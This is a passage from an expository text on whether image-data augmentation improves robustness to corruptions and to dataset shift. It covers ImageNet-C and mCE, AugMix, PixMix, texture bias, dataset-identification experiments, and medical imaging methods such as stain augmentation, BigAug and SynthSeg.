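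*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) calculates the error itself, rather than a bound on it, in a mathematical limit. The main technical difficulty is that earlier exact results required independent examples, and altered copies of the same example are not independent. The calculation applies to a broad class of augmentations and shows that a single augmentation can have competing effects on the error. However, it covers only models whose features are random or frozen, where training adjusts only the final linear layer. In such a model, augmentation can change how much weight the grass gets, but not whether the network learns to detect cows.

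## Does training on some corruptions protect against others?

No training set can include every corruption a network will encounter in use, so it matters whether training on some corruptions helps with others. Early experiments suggested that it helps very little. Researchers have since found perturbations that improve robustness to many corruptions missing from the training data, though part of the gain may come from training perturbations that resemble the test corruptions.

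### Networks trained on one distortion

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared networks with people on distorted photographs. Both sorted the pictures into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The people, tested in a laboratory, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and made 82,880 judgements across twelve kinds of distortion.

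The group then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on a single distortion, such as blur, rotation, low contrast or noise. Each network beat people on its own distortion. On the other distortions, it was sometimes slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes worse.

The clearest failure was between uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on eight distortions, with one of the two noises left out. They did well on all eight but got only 11% to 14% right on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

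This was a hard test because the noise was strong, and the program also turned each picture grey and cut its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. But the problem also occurs with blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues found in 2016 that training on one type of blur was not enough to protect a network against other types.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

At that time each group tested its networks on its own choice of distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a shared test, ImageNet-C. A program damages the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet in 15 ways:

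- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from random variation in the light itself) and impulse noise (a coloured version of salt-and-pepper);
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- digital: changed contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every image.

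Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that a network gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. The small example here uses accuracies from *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020). Its error rates are averages over the five severities.

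| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.7% | 70.7 ÷ 88.6 = 80% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54.2% | 54.2 ÷ 81.9 = 66% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.0% | 32.0 ÷ 56.5 = 57% |

These three average about 68%, and all 15 average 76.7%. ResNet-50's plain average error is 60.8%, so the 76.7% is not the share of images it gets wrong.

A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate in general. ResNet-50's error rises by 36.9 percentage points, from 23.9% on clean images to 60.8% on corrupted ones. AlexNet's rises by 35.4 points, from 43.5% to 78.9%. ResNet-50 is more accurate on corrupted images but loses slightly more accuracy to the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness, measured by this rise in error, had barely changed between the two networks.

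They also asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because the scores would then overstate how well a network copes with unfamiliar corruptions. Training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed. They supplied four extra corruptions for choosing settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (as from rain or mud on a lens) and changed colour saturation.

### Noise of the right strength

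Rusak and colleagues found that Gaussian noise works much better than earlier results had suggested if its strength is right. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, adding noise to half the images in each batch. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A mixture of weaker noise levels gave less protection against corruptions other than noise.

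They also tried noise generated by a second, small network. This network learns to turn random numbers into the noise that makes the classifier fail most often, and the two networks train in alternation. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had proposed another variant in 2019, which adds Gaussian noise only inside a patch of the image.

Rusak and colleagues list the accuracy of all these methods on ResNet-50, along with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of an image:

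| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | The 12 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 76.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% |
| Gaussian noise everywhere | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions. Training on it raised accuracy by 10.2 points across all 15, but by only 4.8 across the 12 that aren't noise. This is still a real gain on corruptions the network hadn't trained on, and accuracy on clean images barely fell. Learned noise increased the 4.8-point gain by just 0.6 points. The patch figures are less comparable because they come from the original paper, not the group's own tests.

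Differences in training may explain why noise transferred here but not in 2018. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise. Rusak's group also kept half of every batch clean and started from a trained network, which worked better than training on noise from scratch.

### AugMix

A long chain of random operations produces varied images, but the object soon becomes unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, instead averaged several short chains:

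1. Build three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels ("posterising").
2. Apply each chain to the original photograph, and average the three results using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original in a random proportion.

If the three chains have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last step mixes in 40% of the original photograph, the final picture is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. The object usually stays recognisable because part of the original remains.

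AugMix also changes the loss. The program makes two mixed versions of each photograph, and the network predicts class probabilities $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the mixed versions. With $M$ as the average of the three, the Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\text{KL}(p_0\,\|\,M) + \text{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \text{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\Big)$$

measures how much the predictions disagree. Here $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,M) = \sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/M_k)$, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training minimises

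$$\ell(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of this consistency loss. The label $y$ appears only with the original photograph, so the mixed versions affect training only through the consistency loss.

Suppose the network gives "cup" a probability of 0.9 for the original, and 0.7 and 0.5 for the two mixed versions, and assigns the remaining probability to "bowl". The average $M$ is 0.7 for cup and 0.3 for bowl. The three KL terms are about 0.116, 0 and 0.087, so JS is about 0.068. JS would be 0 if all three predictions were the same.

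The group measured what each part contributes by testing a network on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% |
| Mixed chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from simply using varied random operations. Adding mixup to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%, so more mixing does not always help.

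On ImageNet-C, training ResNet-50 with AugMix lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. In the same experiments, AutoAugment reached an mCE of 72.7%, and adding noise to patches of the training images reached 74.3%. The patch noise was uniform because the test includes Gaussian noise. The 80.6% baseline is about four points worse than the usual 76.7%, so these scores are not directly comparable with mCE figures from other papers.

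To keep the training augmentations separate from the test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues left noise and blur out of AugMix. They also removed its contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations because these might overlap with the test corruptions, and they removed the same operations from AutoAugment for the comparison.

### DeepAugment and PixMix

AugMix combines simple operations that a person has chosen. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, produces less predictable distortions by tampering with two neural networks that output images, one built to compress images and the other to increase their resolution. It sends a photograph through one of them while randomly zeroing, negating or rearranging some of that network's weights and internal signals. The result has strange colours and textures, but the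 object is usually recognisable. Each network provides one distorted copy of the dataset, and the classifier trains on both copies and the clean originals.

DeepAugment reached an mCE of 60.4% with ResNet-50, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training. Adding AugMix brought the total improvement to more than 23 points. The combination outperformed a larger network trained on about 1,000 times as many labelled images.

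Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, blended photographs with pictures that belong to no class. They wanted patterns with more structure than random noise, so they collected 14,230 fractals (intricate computer-generated patterns) and 4,700 feature visualisations (images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network). The program starts with the clean photograph half the time, and otherwise with a copy altered by one operation. It then does zero to four rounds of mixing, each time adding or multiplying in either a newly altered copy of the photograph or one of the collected pictures. The label doesn't change.

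They compared PixMix with other methods on the same baseline. These are error rates on corrupted images:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutout | 25.9% | 51.5% |
| CutMix | 26.5% | 51.5% |
| mixup | 21.0% | 48.0% |
| AutoAugment | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| AugMix, without consistency loss | 12.4% | 35.4% |
| PixMix | 9.5% | 30.5% |

Cutout and CutMix are popular because they improve clean accuracy, but here they barely improved robustness to corruption or made it slightly worse. The comparison is a little unfair to AugMix, which was run without its consistency loss because that loss needs at least three times the memory. In the AugMix experiments, the loss reduced error by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.9 on CIFAR-100-C. PixMix's lead was larger than that on both benchmarks, so it would probably have stayed ahead by about a point.

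### Fine detail and broad patterns

One explanation for why training on a perturbation helps against some corruptions but not others is that corruptions affect different frequencies in an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies making up broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies making up fine detail. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that training on noise makes networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions but can make them less robust to fog and contrast changes, which mainly affect low frequencies. Noise hides fine detail, so a network trained on noisy images comes to rely less on that detail and more on the broad patterns.

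One test adds a single wave pattern at a time to every test image and records the error. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to their AugMix network, using 32 × 32 waves on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network was robust to low-frequency waves, but its error exceeded 80% for high-frequency ones. A network trained with Cutout was similarly fragile. AugMix made the network much more robust to middle and high frequencies without making it worse at low ones.

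The detailed results of Rusak and colleagues largely fit this explanation. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on eight of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% | 57% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% | 60% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% | 54% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 69% |
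| Contrast | 39% | 39% | 51% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 47% |

Training on noise raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points on pixelation, JPEG compression and frosted glass. The gains on blur make sense because blur removes fine detail, and a network that depends less on fine detail loses less. Accuracy did not improve on contrast changes, and it fell by two points on fog. Adversarial training can have the same weakness in an extreme form. One adversarially trained network recognised only 4.6% of the images in fog, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary network of the same size.

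Frequency alone does not explain AugMix's 12-point gain on contrast, however, or why it did so much better than noise on motion blur.

### The overlap problem

Mintun and colleagues (2021) found that an augmentation improves robustness mostly to corruptions that it resembles. They then built ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), a set of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, and some of the published robustness gains shrank on it.

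Similarity could explain AugMix's results on motion blur and contrast. AugMix contains no blur operation, but averaging a photograph with shifted and rotated copies of itself leaves double edges similar to those from a moving camera. The averaging also tends to reduce contrast. When Rusak and colleagues let their learned noise generator produce small clumps instead of independent pixels, accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%. They attribute the gain to the clumps' resemblance to snowflakes.

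If gains depend on similarity, a better score on ImageNet-C may only mean that the training perturbations were closer to its 15 corruptions, and the network could still fail on damage that nobody thought of. This is a serious objection to the whole line of research. Removing training operations that share a name with a test corruption does not rule this out, because differently named operations can look alike. Rusak and colleagues note that posterising, which AugMix keeps, looks similar to JPEG damage. A fractal laid faintly over a photograph may also look rather like frost on a window.

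One possible reply is that overlap with a benchmark does no harm if the benchmark resembles real damage. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with 1,000 photographs from Flickr that were already blurry. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error. This is good evidence that the reply holds for blur, but blur is one of the easier corruptions to imitate. Agnihotri and colleagues found that, for street scenes, simulated fog predicts performance in real fog much less well than simulated snow predicts performance in real snow.

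The benefit may also not extend to other kinds of images. AugMix, DeepAugment, learned noise and stylised training images all improved ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tested them on pictures of objects made by an image generator, and they did about as well as ordinary training or worse. These pictures are not damaged versions of existing photographs, so the result limits what a good ImageNet-C score can predict but does not contradict the findings on blur.

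### Retraining without the overlap

The other reply is to remove the overlapping perturbations, retrain the network and see whether it is still robust. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) did this for factory inspection, where a network must find products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. In the test, a program randomly leaves each image unchanged, darkens it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrinks the scene by 5%, 10% or 15%. The score is AUROC, the chance that a faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a good one, so guessing gives 50%.

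Researchers trained a classifier with each of two augmentation recipes. The full recipe includes brightness changes and shrinking over the same ranges as the test. The other omits the shrinking and a whole group of brightness and contrast operations.

| Training | Clean images | Perturbed images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 94.9% | 94.1% | 0.8 points |
| Without the overlapping perturbations | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.7 points |

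Training on perturbations that were also in the test made the classifier more accurate overall, but a classifier trained without them lost no more accuracy under perturbation. Efe and Temizel base their claim of robustness only on the version without this overlap. If they had tested only the full recipe, they could not have told whether the classifier was robust or had simply trained on the test conditions.

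Four existing detectors that compare each image with normal examples lost 9.7 to 34.1 points on the same test. Augmentation can't explain all of the difference, because Efe and Temizel also changed how the system makes its decision and trained it on artificial faults. Their second version still included blur, noise and rotation, which may have contributed. Their test perturbations were artificial, and they make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position.

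### Results from late 2025 and 2026

Scores on the older benchmarks have continued to improve. In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues reported 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C after training with generated images redrawn in the styles of paintings, together with rule-based perturbations. Their CIFAR-10-C error was about 6.5%, compared with 9.5% for PixMix in 2021, though the networks were different. They also tested on the corruptions of Mintun and colleagues. In their comparisons, they kept the test sets' noise types out of the noise augmentation, but they also used TrivialAugment, which can change brightness and contrast, so some overlap with the test corruptions remains.

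Results published in 2026 show how much the choice of test can matter. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, proposed a method that alters the network instead of the images. During training, it looks for the filters in a layer whose outputs change least when the input is corrupted. It keeps the most stable ones, typically half, and replaces the rest with flipped and rearranged copies of them. The group combined this with several augmentations and measured the mCE on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄:

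| Augmentation | ImageNet-C, without → with the new method | ImageNet-C̄, without → with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 72.8% → 68.1% | 74.8% → 75.4% |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3% → 67.7% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
| mixup | 71.7% → 68.1% | 71.4% → 71.1% |

The new method improves every score on ImageNet-C by 2.6 to 4.7 points but makes almost no difference on ImageNet-C̄. Without it, TrivialAugment is the best of the three augmentations on ImageNet-C and the worst on ImageNet-C̄, where mixup leads by more than three points. This would be expected if augmentations protect best against corruptions similar to them, since TrivialAugment shares operations with ImageNet-C, while mixup imitates no particular corruption.

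Robustness can also improve on both tests at once. Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained using a modern recipe that combines stronger augmentation with a better training procedure. The mCE fell from 76.7% to 66.5% on ImageNet-C and from 79.4% to 66.1% on ImageNet-C̄. The improvement was larger on ImageNet-C̄, whose corruptions are less familiar, so overlap with ImageNet-C cannot explain it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the augmentation from that of the other changes in the recipe. The benefit also depends on the network. For MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, the modern recipe lowered the mCE by 4.4 points on ImageNet-C̄ but only 0.1 on ImageNet-C.

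## Does augmentation stop a network from overfitting to one dataset?

Augmentation only partly stops a network from overfitting to one dataset. Random perturbations make it hard for the network to memorise individual images, but most images in a dataset also share features, such as the effects of a particular camera or scanner, the framing, or the type of background. A network that relies on these features still gets a high test score because the held-out images share them too. Augmentation removes a shared feature only if the perturbations change it. This has worked very well for some medical images and much less well for ordinary photographs.

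### Guessing which dataset an image came from

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) measured how distinctive datasets are. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a simple classifier (not a neural network) to identify which collection an image came from. It was correct on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Accuracy rose as they added training images and was still rising when they ran out.

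Some of this is unsurprising, since a collection of city streets is easy to tell from one of landscapes. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cut out of the pictures in five collections. The classifier named the right collection for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, another had many racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car.

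These habits matter when a classifier is used on a new dataset. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. Average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every picture of a car above every other picture, averaged 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. Each test collection counts equally in both averages, so harder test sets can't explain the drop. One often overlooked cause is that a classifier learns what a car is partly from pictures without cars, and each collection has a different sample of these.

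Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test with neural networks and three much larger collections of internet images (YFCC, CC and DataComp). A network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the training images for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, so the differences between the collections are easy for a network to learn.

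Augmentation did not hide them. Each figure in the table is the share of held-out images for which the network named the right dataset.

| Augmentation | 10,000 training images per dataset | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 71.9% | 76.8% |
| Random crops | 66.1% | 74.5% | 84.2% |
| Random crops and RandAugment | 70.2% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| The same, with mixup and CutMix | 72.4% | 80.1% | 84.7% |

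The perturbations made the network better at identifying which dataset an image came from, just as they usually make a network better at recognising objects. A control experiment helps explain why. Liu and He drew three sets of images at random from YFCC alone, so there were no systematic differences between the sets. With 10,000 images per set and no augmentation, the network memorised which set each training image belonged to. With augmentation, it could not learn this even for the training images. Either way, it did no better than chance on new images. Augmentation therefore prevents memorisation, and a network that cannot memorise has to learn patterns that many images share. If those patterns are specific to one dataset, augmentation helps the network learn them.

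Liu and He also checked whether the network was using invisible traces, such as each website's compression settings. They altered all the training and test images in the same way and trained a new network for each alteration.

| Alteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong colour changes | 80.2% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Strong noise | 75.1% |
| Shrinking to 64 by 64 pixels | 78.4% |
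| Shrinking to 32 by 32 pixels | 68.4% |

Each image had only one alteration, so the network could have used colour traces in the blurred images and compression traces in the recoloured ones. But even at 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves very little fine detail, accuracy was still twice chance. Much of the difference between the datasets is probably in what the pictures show. The volunteers, for example, associated DataComp with products on white backgrounds and YFCC with people and scenery.

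None of this proves that a network trained to recognise cups relies on such habits. Liu and He rewarded their network for finding them, but a cup classifier will use them only if they help it recognise cups. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) also warns against treating high accuracy on this task as direct evidence that the datasets differ in meaning. The drop from 53.4% to 27.5% is better evidence of harm, although it comes from classifiers that are now obsolete.

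### Texture and shape

Texture is present throughout ordinary photographs, and networks rely on it much more than people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture indicate different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

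A network has little need to learn the shapes of objects to do well on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of a cat, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the test images.

To make texture useless as a cue, the group created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and keeping its label. Brush strokes replace a cat's fur, but its outline mostly survives. The network with small patches scored only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the redrawn pictures, which is good evidence that the texture cue was gone. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified 81% of the conflicting cases by shape.

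| ResNet-50 trained on | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Score for finding objects in another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Training only on the redrawn pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points, because texture is also a useful cue. Training on both kinds of picture avoided this loss and helped the network find objects. The network trained only on redrawn pictures also handled almost every distortion tested, such as noise and changed contrast, better than the ordinary network did, but it did not handle blur better. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this robustness to its use of shape. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because the redrawn pictures also exposed the network to a huge variety of colours and fine patterns, which alone might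 have made it more robust.

Simpler perturbations also shift the balance between shape and texture, sometimes towards texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compared networks trained on random resized crops with networks trained on the centre of each photograph. Random crops lowered the share of shape answers in all four networks tested, from 28.4% to 19.5% in ResNet-50. A random crop often cuts off part of an object's outline, while a small piece of fur still looks like fur, so the network learns that texture is the more dependable cue. Random crops are the most widely used perturbation, and they raised ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 70.7% to 76.6% even though they made it rely more on texture as a shortcut.

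Changing colours, blurring and adding noise had the opposite effect, because all three disturb texture more than outline. Hermann and colleagues added perturbations one after another and tested each network on ImageNet and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes.

| Perturbations | Shape answers | ImageNet | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour changes | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
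| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + perturbing more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour changes alone gave most of the improvement on drawings and did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet. The last two steps made the network choose shape more often without improving its accuracy on drawings, so a stronger preference for shape does not always mean better recognition. The results otherwise agree with the earlier example of a model with two cues, which learned to rely on whichever cue had no noise.

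### Tissue slides from other laboratories

Pathology laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with two dyes: hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. Each laboratory's procedure gives slightly different colours. A network trained on slides from one laboratory can learn a shortcut, identifying cancer by a particular shade of purple. Testing on held-out slides from that laboratory won't reveal the shortcut, because the same procedure coloured them.

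In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) trained networks for four tasks, such as finding tumour cells in lymph nodes, using only slides from one Dutch hospital, Radboudumc in Nijmegen. They tested the networks on nine other sets of slides, eight from other centres and one that Radboudumc had stained and scanned differently. They repeated every experiment five times, training 760 networks in total.

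Their stain augmentation has three steps:

1. Estimate from each pixel's colour how much of each dye is present.
2. Change the amount of each dye slightly and independently.
3. Turn the new amounts back into a colour.

The scores are AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the factory inspection test, and guessing gives 0.5. Each column in the table uses the perturbations from the column to its left and adds more.

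| Test slides | Rotation and mirroring | + scaling, warping, noise, blur, brightness and contrast | + stain augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, Utrecht | 0.406 | 0.177 | 0.968 |
| Lymph nodes, Rijnstate Hospital | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.946 |
| Dividing cells in breast tissue | 0.965 | 0.906 | 0.996 |
| Prostate, Radboudumc with different staining | 0.631 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| Average of all nine sets | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

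On the Utrecht slides, the networks without stain augmentation did worse than guessing. Those trained with only rotation and mirroring also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.375. The perturbations in the middle column barely helped on average and sometimes made performance worse. Adding small changes to the two dyes solved most of the problem, and colour augmentation lowered performance by less than 1% on slides from the training hospital. Shifting the image's hue and saturation, which requires no knowledge of the dyes, worked about as well if the shifts were strong.

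The alternative is to remove the colour variation. Tellez and colleagues also trained networks on grey images, using the perturbations in the middle column. Their average AUC works out at 0.94, almost as high as with stain augmentation, but the group ranked this method lower because it did slightly worse on most test sets. Several programs that convert every slide to one standard colouring gave no clear advantage over stain augmentation alone, and took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours per slide.

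### Scans from other hospitals

MRI scans differ between hospitals in sharpness, noise, brightness and contrast, depending on the manufacturer and the settings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?*, tried to cover all these differences at once. Their method, now known as BigAug, applies up to nine perturbations in sequence to each training scan, each with a probability of one half. The perturbations are sharpening, blurring, noise, a brightness shift, a contrast change, a random rescaling of the intensities, rotation, scaling and warping. The last three also move the organ in the image, so the method applies them to the label as well.

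The label here is an outline of an organ, which an expert has drawn in three dimensions. The usual score is the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where $A$ is the region that the network marks and $B$ is the expert's. If both regions contain 100 points and share 80 of them, the score is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%.

The group trained networks to outline the prostate and the left atrium of the heart in MRI scans, and the left ventricle in ultrasound. They trained each network on 8 to 26 scans from a single dataset and tested it on two or three other datasets. With random cropping as the only perturbation, the networks averaged 49.8% on these other datasets. The best single perturbation, a change of either brightness or contrast, raised the average to 63.6%. The best four together raised it to 74.9%, and all nine raised it to 80.0%. Combining perturbations helped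 most on one set of heart scans, where random cropping alone scored 4.4% and adding any one perturbation scored at most 12.7%, but all nine together scored 65.5%. These scans presumably differed from the training scans in several ways at once, so correcting for one difference helped little.

Zhang and colleagues also trained on 465 prostate scans from medical centres around the world. These are the average scores on the three prostate datasets that neither network had trained on:

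| Training scans | Random crops only | All nine perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 26, from one dataset | 65.1% | 84.0% |
| 465, from many centres | 87.4% | 89.8% |

Perturbing 26 scans gave most of the benefit of collecting 465. Training on the 465 scans without the nine perturbations still worked better, and adding the perturbations gained only 2.4 points. BigAug is therefore most useful to people who have few scans from few places.

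Other groups have had less success with BigAug. *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Intensity Attack for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) found that it raised the average Dice score on prostate scans from six sites only from 79.8% to 80.35%, and lowered the score at two of the sites. *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization* (2020) found that it worsened results on spinal cord scans with its original settings, and improved them somewhat after a wide search for better ones. Both groups were proposing rival methods, so they had little incentive to get the most out of BigAug. Even so, the spinal cord result shows that augmentation strengths that suit one organ may not suit another.

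### Brain scans with random contrast

*SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2021) goes further and trains a network without any real scans, aiming to label the parts of the brain in any kind of scan. White matter is brighter than grey matter in one kind of MRI scan and darker in another, so a network trained on one kind usually fails on the other.

The program starts from a label map, a three-dimensional picture of a brain that records only which structure is at each point. For every training step it does the following:

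1. Pick one of 1,020 label maps, then rotate, stretch and warp it.
2. Draw a random average brightness between 0 and 255 for each structure, and a random amount of variation around it. Fill in the structure with those values.
3. Make some regions gradually brighter or darker, as the magnetic field of a real scanner does, and change the overall contrast.
4. Blur the result and remove slices, to imitate scanners that take thicker slices further apart.

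White matter may therefore be nearly black in one training image and nearly white in the next, so the network can only use the arrangement of the structures to identify them. The labels are always exact, because the program makes the image from them. This is a borderline case of augmentation, since the program perturbs a real label map but invents the image. Billot and colleagues took the approach from domain randomization, in which engineers train robots in simulators with random colours and lighting.

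SynthSeg was compared with a network of the same design trained on real scans of the common T1 type, augmented with similar warps and intensity changes.

| Test scans | Trained on real T1 scans | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|
| T1, from a training dataset | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| T1, seven other datasets combined | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| T1, another dataset (15 people) | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| T2, a different type of MRI | Unusable | 0.86 |
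| FLAIR, another type, with 5 mm slices | Unusable | 0.78 |
| CT, which uses X-rays | Unusable | 0.76 |

SynthSeg was slightly worse on scans like those the other network had trained on and better elsewhere. It also scored higher on FLAIR and CT scans than every other method compared, including those that adapt to each new type of scan, though the CT result comes from only six people. For most datasets, the reference labels came from another program rather than an expert, and the group treats all scores above 0.85 as equally good. The small leads on T1 scans therefore mean little, but the success on other types is far too large to depend on how the labels were made.

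Training on more realistic images gave worse results. Separate networks, each trained on artificial scans with contrast and resolution tailored to one type of test scan, scored 2.6 points lower on average than a single network trained on everything. Slightly narrower brightness ranges made no difference, but much narrower ones lowered the score by 2.1 points. A range that is too wide seems safer here than one that misses some real scans, at least when the labels stay exact.

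Random contrast does not create new anatomy, however, and warping healthy brains was not enough to imitate brains with very large fluid-filled spaces. When trained on only the 20 label maps that experts had drawn, SynthSeg did noticeably worse on older people and people with Alzheimer's disease, whose brains have often shrunk. Adding 1,000 maps from a wider range of people raised its score by 4.7 points for the 30 people in one dataset with the largest fluid-filled spaces.

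### Newly collected photographs

The results for ordinary photographs are much weaker. Taori and colleagues tested whether techniques that make ImageNet models robust to corruption also help on new photographs. Their measure of how far a model exceeds the accuracy expected of it, mentioned earlier, is called effective robustness. The expectation comes from the 78 ordinary models, whose accuracies on the old and new test sets lie close to a straight line on a suitably stretched scale. If $\beta(a)$ is the accuracy on the new set that this line predicts for a model with accuracy $a$ on the old set, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

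$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

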